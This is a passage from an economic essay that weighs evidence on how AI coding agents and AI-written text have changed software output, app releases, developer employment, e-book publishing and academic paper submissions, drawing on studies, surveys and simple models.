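The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
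| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Developers who worked alongside an agent changed 741 percent more lines of code but made only 20 percent more releases. The gains from all three generations add up to about 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases.

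The cumulative figures are sums of estimates from different groups of developers, so no single group showed a gain of 180 percent. The 30 percent gain in releases leaves out autonomous agents, because the team could not tell which releases were due to them. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 145 percent, still far larger than the gain in releases.

The team also ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine. Developers who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits and 12 percent more releases. Some of this may be a real benefit of Docker, but some probably reflects people adopting tools during busy periods. Even if busy periods explained the whole increase, the effect of interactive agents on commits would remain large. The evidence on releases is much weaker, since the gain from autocomplete is smaller than the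 gain from Docker. The gain in releases from interactive agents also varies by product, from 29 percent for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex.

The percentages are averages over people, and less active developers gained much more in the study, so the percentages are larger than the growth in total output. For example, if one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but together they make only 11 percent more commits. Interactive agents produced no measurable increase in releases among the tenth of developers who already released most often.

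The estimate is also biased in the other direction, because the team could calculate a percentage gain in releases only for developers who had released something in the eleven weeks before they adopted the tool. The estimate leaves out anyone who first released software with AI's help, as well as people using products like Replit and Lovable that let non-programmers build apps. The optimists expect much of the new software to come from these people.

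### Why the gains shrink

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as six layers, from lines of code up to releases. At each layer, a developer combines what comes up from the layer below with further effort, such as checking that files work together or deciding whether a change is ready. If x is the output of the layer below and e is the effort, the layer produces

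y = [α · x^ρ + (1 − α) · e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between x and e, and α is the weight on x. Suppose a tool multiplies x by A while effort stays the same. The layer's output then rises by a factor of

G = [θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage rise in y for each one percent rise in x, measured before the tool arrives. If we choose units that make x and e both equal to 1 at the start, θ is the same number as α.

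The team chose the values that best fitted the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. These values make ρ equal to −3. A small increase in code raises the next layer by three quarters as much in percentage terms, but this fraction falls quickly as the increase grows. Doubling the code raises the next layer by 43 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by just under 59 percent. As A grows, A^−3 shrinks towards zero and G approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.587, so even unlimited code would raise the next layer by at most about 59 percent.

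Each layer above loses more of the gain. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these figures:

| Layer | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Unlimited code, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing alone could bring. Interactive agents exceeded that limit, with 187 percent more files and 20 percent more releases. The team attributes this to the agents also helping at higher layers, such as by assembling changes across many files and summarising them for a reviewer.

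The ceiling depends on two numbers that the team fitted to five measurements and assumed to be the same at every layer, and the team describes the results as suggestive. The formula also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing and releasing, which would raise the ceiling. The ceiling would disappear if AI could do the remaining work at every layer without a person. Inside firms, the tightest bottleneck may well be reviewing pull requests.

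The tools are also improving quickly. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The developer data end in March 2026, so they don't cover later models.

### More apps, about the same use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so the team also looked at software stores. It grouped apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's ratings or downloads over its first three months. Apple doesn't publish download counts, so the team used the number of ratings for iPhone apps. It counted an app as having almost no users if it got fewer than 10 ratings on the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions.

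| Store | New apps per month | Total early use | Share with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025, about 100,000 in April 2026 | Flat | 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as before | 18% to 31% |

On SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, the number of new projects did not accelerate. The recovery in new apps on Google Play followed a long decline from more than 120,000 a month in 2020.

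Other counts for 2026 also show a rise in new apps. Sensor Tower, which estimates app-store activity, put new iPhone apps at 235,800 in the first quarter, up 84 percent on a year earlier, according to The Information. Sellers (2026) reports in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* that the firm's estimate for the first half of the year was about 560,000. That implies about 108,000 a month in the second quarter. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that the number of new apps had doubled in a year, but downloads rose only 2 percent.

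Appfigures, a rival tracker, found a smaller rise of 60 percent in the first quarter. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* generally takes such trackers' reports "with a large grain of salt" but finds this one believable. Trackers estimate the number of new apps by repeatedly scanning the store. If they count only apps still on sale today, they miss those Apple has removed, so earlier years look smaller and growth looks faster. Demirer and colleagues used weekly snapshots going back to 2020 to avoid this. They also left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung.

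Some reports confuse new apps with submissions, which also include updates to existing apps. An AppleInsider article, for example, describes Sensor Tower's count of new apps as "submissions". According to the same article, Apple told reporters that it had processed more than 200,000 submissions a week over twelve weeks. That comes to at least 2.4 million, about ten times Sensor Tower's count of new apps for a quarter.

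The surge looks less extraordinary over a longer period. According to The Information, the number of new iPhone apps per year fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, then grew 30 percent to nearly 600,000 in 2025. That implies nearly 900,000 new apps in 2016, so developers released about a third fewer in 2025 than they did without AI in 2016. The pace did not pass the 2016 level until 2026.

### Poor apps or slow discovery?

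Many of the new apps may not be good enough. AI makes it easier to write an app, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want. Cheaper development also draws in projects that wouldn't have seemed worth the trouble before. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* takes this view. "Vibecoded" software is software that people make by describing what they want to an AI.

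The other possibility is that good apps are going unnoticed. People find apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and none of these grows just because there are more apps. In 2026 the app review site MacStories reported that developers were sending it far more apps, but that the mix of good and bad had not changed much. Developers who write to a review site are probably more serious than average, and MacStories acknowledged that it might not be seeing the worst apps.

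Demirer and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Following the same apps for longer could do so. If discovery is slow, apps from 2025 should gain more users in their second and third years than earlier apps did. If the apps are poor, most will stay unused.

A wider choice of apps can also benefit people who don't spend more time on them, because some will find one that suits them better. The team rules this out because a growing share of new apps fails to reach even a small audience, but the number that do reach one can still rise if releases grow fast enough. On Sensor Tower's counts, new iPhone apps rose from about 43,000 a month in early 2025 to 79,000 a year later. If the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number of such apps still rose from about 9,000 a month to 11,000. A modest benefit is therefore possible, though a much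 smaller one than the growth in releases would suggest.

App stores may also be a bad place to look for a rebound. In Jevons's account, better furnaces raised demand for iron by lowering its price. Most phone apps were already free to download, so cheaper code can't make them much cheaper, and users have limited time. Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *App Store-Umsätze* that worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.4 billion. But generative AI apps contributed the most, and people pay for those because of what the AI does, whoever wrote the app's code.

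### Twelve applications in twelve days

App stores mostly sell to consumers. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) of the University of Utah looked for signs of growth elsewhere, beginning with package registries, which are public libraries of code that programmers reuse in their own software.

On PyPI, the Python registry, the number of new packages grew 26 percent a year before ChatGPT, 1 percent a year from then until coding agents arrived in February 2025, and 23 percent a year after that. On crates.io, the Rust registry, the rates for the same periods were 39, 19 and 123 percent. So agents may have pushed Rust's growth well above its earlier pace, while Python's only returned to roughly where it had been. Growth also accelerated on both registries when the researchers counted only packages with more than one version, to exclude throwaway projects. They warn that spam,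 changes in registry rules and a changing population of developers could also affect the counts.

Coding agents often add a line to a commit crediting themselves. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found 16.46 million public commits with such a credit, almost twenty times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87 percent of them. The increase overstates the growth in programmers' output, because many of these commits replace ones that people would have written by hand. The count also depends on developers' habits, because the credit is optional. Uploads of code to public projects rose 80 percent in the year to early 2026, compared with an earlier average of 15 percent a year.

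Malo and colleagues also describe an extreme case. In autumn 2026, an open-source project called the Craft suite set out to reproduce twelve commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. In twelve days of public work, contributors made 11,760 commits, and the code grew to 2.6 million lines, with almost 31,000 test functions. Contributors credited an AI in at least 61 percent of the commits.

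The project's plans describe nine of the applications as alpha versions, meaning early and incomplete, and three as less developed than that. They rate the typical application as 50 percent ready for real work. The suite's files were downloaded more than 4 million times, but that figure includes automatic updates, so it isn't a count of users. Malo and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually fast and visible, so it is evidence of how quickly people can now produce code with AI, but not of what a typical team achieves.

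### Building instead of buying

Levie's ten-person firm built an app because it had never had one, but a firm that already pays for software could have an agent build a replacement and stop paying. This would increase the amount of software written while reducing spending on software. Malo and colleagues compare the full costs of buying and building. The cost of buying covers the subscription, the work of connecting and administering the product, and the risk of being unable to stop using it. The cost of building covers writing and checking the software, moving from the old product, hosting and maintenance, and the expected cost of failures.

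Suppose a team of 20 pays $15 a month each for a tool that records their screens, which costs $10,800 over three years. Building a replacement takes 20 hours of staff time and $300 in AI fees. Checking it takes another 15 hours, and maintenance takes two hours a month. At $100 an hour, the replacement costs $11,000 over three years, so the team should keep its subscription. Building the tool accounts for only about a fifth of that $11,000. If maintenance took one hour a month, the replacement would cost $7,400 and the team should switch. The team would have to pay for all the maintenance itself, whereas the seller can spread that cost over thousands of customers.

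A McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite, suggests that some firms are building software instead of buying it. Of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 32 percent said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let its own staff make an equivalent. The survey did not cover how much money was involved or how well the replacements worked.

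US national accounts show no shift from buying software to developing it in-house. Software that firms develop for their own use fell from 14.0 percent of all software investment in 2022 to 13.3 percent in 2025, while the packaged software they buy rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent.

Both findings could be true. If a typical organisation considers 50 software purchases and has a 0.8 percent chance of skipping each one, about a third of organisations will skip at least one, but sellers will lose less than 1 percent of their sales. The accounts also value software that a firm builds for itself by what it pays its developers, so if the same developers build twice as much with AI, the recorded investment stays the same. The most recent annual figures are for 2025, before many firms had much experience with coding agents.

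Installations also grew on both sides. Malo and colleagues counted how often Mac users installed certain programs through Homebrew, a tool popular with programmers. Yearly installations of Postman, a commercial program for testing how software systems communicate, rose from about 63,000 in 2019 to 139,000 in 2026, while those of Bruno, a free alternative, grew from almost none to 76,000. Bruno's developers started it before ChatGPT was released, so its success may owe little to AI.

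### Software for private use

Most of these counts leave out software that people make for themselves. Schmidt's newsletter tool and his system for managing clients will never appear in an app store, and an office manager's script for merging invoices will probably not reach a package registry or a public GitHub page. A statistician who values in-house software by developers' pay will not count the manager's time. If cheap code mainly serves latent demand of this kind, useful software could grow a lot and barely show up in these counts, and so could software that no professional has checked.

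In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 respondents described the software they build in-house. About 77 percent build small scripts, 63 percent build internal tools for their team, and only 19 percent said they were replacing a paid product. This fits the idea that most in-house software is work nobody would have paid a vendor for. But programmers wrote many scripts before AI, and a single survey can't show how many more they write now.

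Demirer and colleagues used internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to check how much their own data miss. In November 2025, only 24 percent of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent had used it on a public project. The rest had used it only on private projects, where the researchers could not see what they built or whether anyone used it.

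## Are more people employed to make software?

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports from official surveys that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so firms needed more developers although each unit of software took less of their time.

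The number of developers is the strongest part of this evidence. Bessen infers from the growth rates that demand for software is elastic, as demand for cotton cloth once was. But as with coal and AI tokens, we can't tell from growth in output alone whether lower prices caused that growth.

### How statisticians measure software output

Statisticians calculate real software output by dividing what firms spend on software by an index of software prices. If spending rises 7 percent while prices fall 2 percent, real output has grown by about 9 percent.

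The price index is the hardest part to measure. A new version of a program is a different product from the old one, so statisticians have to judge how much of any price change reflects better quality. No two custom programs are alike, and in-house software has no price. If statisticians value in-house software by developers' pay, as the national accounts do, they miss whatever AI adds to each developer's output. If they use the price index for packaged software, a bank's own developers seem to become more productive whenever a software company cuts its prices.

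An error of about two percentage points a year in the price index could account for the whole rise in productivity growth since 2022. Bessen has only three years of data for that period and calls the result preliminary. The developer count doesn't depend on the index.

### Who counts as a developer

A wider count is less encouraging. Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* counts one occupation, while Crane and Soto's *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), a Federal Reserve paper, counts a group of occupations that depend heavily on programming, including web developers, database administrators and some scientists. This group had about 5.7 million workers in late 2022. It grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

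| What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers (Bessen) | about 2.1 million, November 2022 | 2.5 million, February 2026 |
| All programming-heavy occupations (Crane and Soto) | growing 4.9% a year | growing about 1% a year |
| Full-time "computer programmers" | 422,000 in 2022 | 352,000 in 2025 |
| Everyone working in computer systems design | 2.48 million, March 2023 | 2.36 million, September 2026 |

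Growing at 1 percent a year, the wider group would have gained fewer than 200,000 jobs by early 2026. If software developers gained 400,000, the other occupations in the group must have lost roughly 200,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series for full-time programmers fell by 70,000 over about the same time, though some of those people may just have been reclassified as developers, as happened in earlier decades.

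The last row comes from the Bureau's count of jobs by industry, as reported by the blogger Pallás (2026) in *Good Night, and Good Luck*. Computer systems design consists largely of contractors that build software and run computer systems for other firms. Fewer than half of its workers are in Crane and Soto's group, so the industry can shrink while the occupation grows. Crane and Soto also found that since late 2022, the number of coders has been flat in industries where they make up more than a tenth of the staff and has grown by about 2 percent a year elsewhere. That fits the optimists' idea that firms outside the technology industry had unmet needs for software, but it could also be because the technology industry hired too many people during the pandemic.

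The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projects 267,700 more software developer jobs between 2024 and 2034, an increase of 15.8 percent, or only about 1.5 percent a year. That implies about 1.7 million developers in 2024, far below Bessen's number, presumably because the two come from different surveys.

### The hiring boom that ended before ChatGPT

Job advertisements fell much more sharply than jobs. Pallás used data from the job site Indeed to show that American software postings peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. They had fallen 39 percent, more than half of their total fall, by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later.

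The Federal Reserve began raising its main interest rate two weeks after the peak, and took it from about 0.1 to 5.3 percent in a year and a half. Higher rates discourage software projects because a firm pays developers now and earns the money back later. Suppose a project costs $1 million and will return $1.2 million in five years. At an interest rate of 0.1 percent, that return is worth about $1.19 million today, so the project is worth starting. At 5.3 percent, it is worth about $930,000, which is less than the project costs.

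American tax law also changed in 2022. Firms had been able to deduct developers' salaries from taxable income at once, but now had to spread the deduction over five years. A company that spent all its revenue on developers could therefore owe tax despite making no profit. Congress reversed the change in July 2025. Pallás could find no serious study of how the 2022 change affected hiring, and Crane and Soto describe conflicting results on whether it reduced research spending.

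Crane and Soto tried to remove the effects of the hiring cycle by calculating how many coders there would have been if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. They reasoned that software companies cutting back because borrowing is expensive should shed accountants and salespeople as well as coders. Since ChatGPT's release, actual coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than this calculation implies, a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs after three years.

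They warn against reading that as 500,000 jobs lost to AI, partly because many of those people would have found other work. Their method also can't separate the effect of AI from other things that specifically affected coders, such as the tax change. The shortfall widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which makes sense if firms took time to adopt AI, but a statistical test showed one break in the trend in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When they made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. I would treat the slowdown as real, but how much of it is due to AI as unknown.

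Since then, postings have partly recovered. Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, found that American software postings rose almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and mid-2026, while all postings fell 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Fortune (2026) reported that British software postings had risen 14 percent since January 2025, while all vacancies had fallen about 10 percent. The timing is no better evidence that coding agents caused the recovery than it was that ChatGPT caused the fall, and the tax change ended during the same period.

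### Deciding and delivering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the reason there haven't been mass layoffs will last. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, executing the design and delivering the result. AI has greatly reduced the work of executing the design, but people still have to weigh users' needs, the market and the applicable rules to decide what to build. They also have to test the software, maintain it and answer for its failures. Both kinds of work require a deep understanding of the system, which takes time to develop.

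They argue that coding was never most of the job, citing a review of older studies in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time on it. They also expect the amount of decision-making work to stay constant as AI improves. Once AI can make a certain decision, every competitor can use AI to make it, so people turn to harder decisions that can still set a product apart.

The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and also cited AI, after an investor had campaigned for lower costs. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, journalists linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

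Layoff notices in New York are more systematic evidence. Since March 2025, companies filing notice of a mass layoff in the state have been able to tick a box for technological innovation or automation. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, whose 46 workers were about 0.2 percent of those laid off. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. But companies that boast of AI to investors have little reason to hide it, so if AI was causing many layoffs, it is hard to explain why no company ticked the box in the first year.

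However, layoffs are a poor test of the larger claim. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that firms using AI would hire more slowly instead of firing people who know their systems, since ordinary departures shrink the workforce within a few years. If so, New York's forms would look the same whether or not AI was reducing the number of developers. In a survey they cite of over 1,000 executives, only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, but 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of it. People lost their jobs in those cuts too, even if the executives were wrong about AI.

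The weakest step in the argument is the one from accountability to employment. A company may always need a person to answer for its software, but one engineer could answer for ten products if the agents checked their work well enough that the engineer rarely had to. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that today's AI is too unreliable for that, which is a claim about present capabilities. They also reply that society can choose to keep people in control through law and professional norms. That seems plausible for a hospital's records, but I doubt the law will require it for a restaurant's booking page.

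### Fewer beginners

If AI reduces hiring before it causes layoffs, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment by age.

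From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The exposed group was therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the young group shrank mainly because firms hired fewer people. Among software developers, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

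The best-known reply is *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, which sells AI. They point out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, and that almost half of the drop in the number of young developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few large firms were using AI to produce anything. They blame interest rates, and they show how an ordinary hiring freeze could look like a loss of junior jobs. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody is hired or fired for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

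Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. After they adjusted for changes in each firm's total hiring, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain much of the earlier fall. They rejected interest rates as the main explanation because the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates, while construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. They have since added that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

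That last point is weaker than it looks. If firms cut their intake of 22-year-olds by a fifth in 2022 and never restored it, the group aged 22 to 25 would go on shrinking for four years, as each smaller intake replaced a larger one. The gap would widen until 2026 without any further cut in hiring. But ageing can't easily explain their finding that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

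The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work, but it shrinks when they adjust for education. It is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports a relative shortfall of about 12 percent in national survey data, but the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed.

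Comparisons between firms have a different problem, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire differently anyway. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment inside firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites other researchers who found that the apparent effect becomes much weaker in some settings after adjusting for remote work, or who found no distinct fall in junior hiring. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to detailed records of jobs and pay and found effects close to zero, including for people early in their careers. Their 2025 study was too early to capture much of the effect of coding agents.

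The evidence from job postings is mixed too. Iscenko and Millet found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from 2022. The recovery has been less even, with Indeed Hiring Lab attributing 71 percent of the increase in American software postings between May 2025 and May 2026 to senior roles. Postings have also become a less reliable guide to hiring, because AI makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that employers now post more jobs and are less intent on filling them, which is itself a small rebound effect.

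I think there is good evidence that hiring of young developers has weakened, but only poor evidence that AI caused most of the decline before 2024. AI is a more plausible cause in later years. If firms keep hiring few beginners, they will eventually run short of the experienced developers they now compete for, which would raise those developers' pay even if total demand for developers stopped growing.

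### What could reverse the growth

Bessen argues that output per developer has risen 150 percent since 2003 while jobs multiplied, so it is hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would have a different effect. But the earlier gain took 22 years. At the old rate of 3.9 percent a year, a 50 percent gain would take more than ten years. If it arrived in a single year while output kept growing at 9.3 percent, firms would need about 27 percent fewer developers by the end of that year, and the number would take between four and five years to recover. Demand would have to grow much faster to prevent this drop.

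Growth might instead slow down. Bessen says the pattern could end if demand is satiated, as it was for cloth. Consumers may already be close to that point, since their use of phone apps has grown little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more room for growth inside businesses, where software can take over steps that people now do by hand. Coding jobs have grown faster outside the technology industry, which somewhat supports this view, but nobody has measured how much business demand is left.

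Bessen also accepts that employment would fall if software no longer needed human labour, but thinks people will be needed for the near future to design and verify products. Employment could fall well before that point. Suppose people spend 30 hours deciding and checking for every 10 hours of coding. If agents did all the coding, the work would fall by a quarter, and demand would have to grow by a third to keep employment the same. If agents also halved the other 30 hours, only 15 of the original 40 would remain, and demand would have to grow by 167 percent.

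The remaining possibility is that customers build software without hiring developers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this not to happen. They note that people had the same hopes for FORTRAN and later languages, and write that "It never happened." That is too strong, because General Motors' engineers did learn to write their own FORTRAN programs, and millions of office workers wrote small programs in spreadsheets. But the number of professionals did not fall, because demand for larger systems grew at the same time. If a restaurant owner builds a booking tool with an agent and cancels a subscription, the software company that sold it will lose revenue and may hire fewer developers the next year.

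## What happens when reports, papers and books become cheap to write?

A market report has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, whereas a restaurant's booking tool works even if nobody reads its code. Readers have limited time, so demand for analysis can stop growing long before people run out of questions.

Suppose a manager spends six hours writing a memo and eight colleagues each spend half an hour reading it, for a total of ten hours. If AI cuts the writing to 15 minutes, the total falls to 4.25 hours. Writing is 24 times faster, but the total time falls only by a factor of about 2.4, and a better writing tool can't reduce it below the four hours spent reading. If the manager now sends two memos instead of one, the total is 8.5 hours, which is still less than the original ten, but the colleagues spend eight hours reading instead of four.

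*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) expresses the same limit as a ratio. If each researcher produces k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to check each one falls to about 1/k of what it was.

### Three times as many books

Book buyers can ignore new titles as easily as phone users ignore new apps. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that monthly releases of new English-language e-books on Amazon held steady at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through an AI detector, which flagged almost none of those released before 2023 but more than 60 percent by the end of 2025.

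Amazon disputes the count. It said its internal figures did not show that much growth but would not share them, according to FlowingData. Copyright registrations and ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books, have not surged either, though many people who self-publish e-books use neither. The detector's results are some evidence for the count, because the share of books it flagged is close to the share that would explain all the growth since 2022.

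The economists Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book. They measure it by the number of customer ratings, which closely tracks sales in a separate set of Amazon data. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they used how quickly books of different ages gained ratings between February and April 2026 to project each book's total six years after release.

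On this measure, AI books attracted 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks. As the share of AI books grew, the average quality of new books fell.

Readers could still gain because, as with apps, the number of good books can rise while average quality falls. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books of the same rank, such as the 500th-best in a category and month. As releases grew, books ranked below the top 200 were better than earlier books of the same rank, but the top 200 did not improve.

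To put a value on the wider choice, they estimated consumer surplus, the benefit readers get beyond what they pay. AI books raised it by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. But the model assumes that readers can compare all the books without any effort, so it leaves out the time they spend passing over bad ones, and an extra book can never make them worse off. The 2025 figure also relies heavily on projection, since those books had been on sale for at most 15 months.

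Much of the quality gap comes from which authors use AI. Authors whose earlier books sold poorly were more likely to adopt it. When the economists compared books by the same author, only 35 to 40 percent of the gap remained, and this remainder shrank each year. Authors who had published before 2023 released more books afterwards, so the newcomers did not drive them out.

### Twice as many papers

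Like courts, journal editors have to deal with whatever people submit. So do the volunteers who moderate arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the papers submitted that month generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

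AI accounts for part of this growth. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted on three sites from January 2018 to June 2024. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared the author's output with that of similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (social science). These figures may be too high because authors may have adopted AI when they already had more papers to write, just as developers take up coding tools when they are busy. The data also end before much more capable models arrived.

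The most detailed evidence on what happens next comes from one management journal, *Organization Science*. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 of the journal's first-round submissions since January 2021 and 10,389 reviews. Submissions rose 42 percent after ChatGPT's release. The team scored each abstract for AI writing with the detector that Reimers and Waldfogel used, and tracked editors' decisions.

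| AI score of abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT | Rejected before outside review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Papers that scored above 30 percent made up a quarter of submissions but received 11 percent of the invitations to revise. To keep up, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. The editors are volunteers, and some deputy editors now handle over 250 manuscripts a year.

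As with books, weaker papers tend to involve heavier use of AI. When the team compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted rejection. Heavy AI use is therefore better evidence that a paper is weak than that AI made it weak.

As AI makes papers easier to write, editors also lose a clue they used to rely on. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship reversed. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Xie, an editor, says that careful authors' polished papers have become harder to reject at the first screening, so more of them go to associate editors. Another editor, Wang, invites about five reviewers to get two reviews.

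### Making authors choose

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still reached 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 1,350 a day, about the same rate as in September, which is a day shorter. Growth may have paused, but one month is too short to tell. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers a month, and co-authors may be able to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

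A limit could help even if it barely reduces the total. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, considers an author who has M drafts but may submit only K. If the drafts' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the author submits the best ones, their average quality is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

Suppose each author may submit only two papers, and the quality of drafts is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An author who submits the best two of three drafts can expect their quality to average 0.63. If AI raises the number of drafts to ten, and the new ones are no worse than the old, the expected average rises to 0.86 and reviewers read no more than before.

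This works only if authors can rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence that they can. At one computer science conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are still far too confident about their chances. At another conference, the median author expected a 70 percent chance of acceptance when only about 25 percent of papers got in. Some journals charge a fee instead, which lets an author with many good papers submit them all but can price out authors with little money.

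Avasthi (2026), a scientist, objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to the spare time of volunteer moderators. Someone who completes four good papers in a month must hold two back, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Her objection is strongest if AI is raising the number of good papers as fast as the total, but the *Organization Science* figures suggest that this isn't happening, at least at that journal.

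### Documents at work

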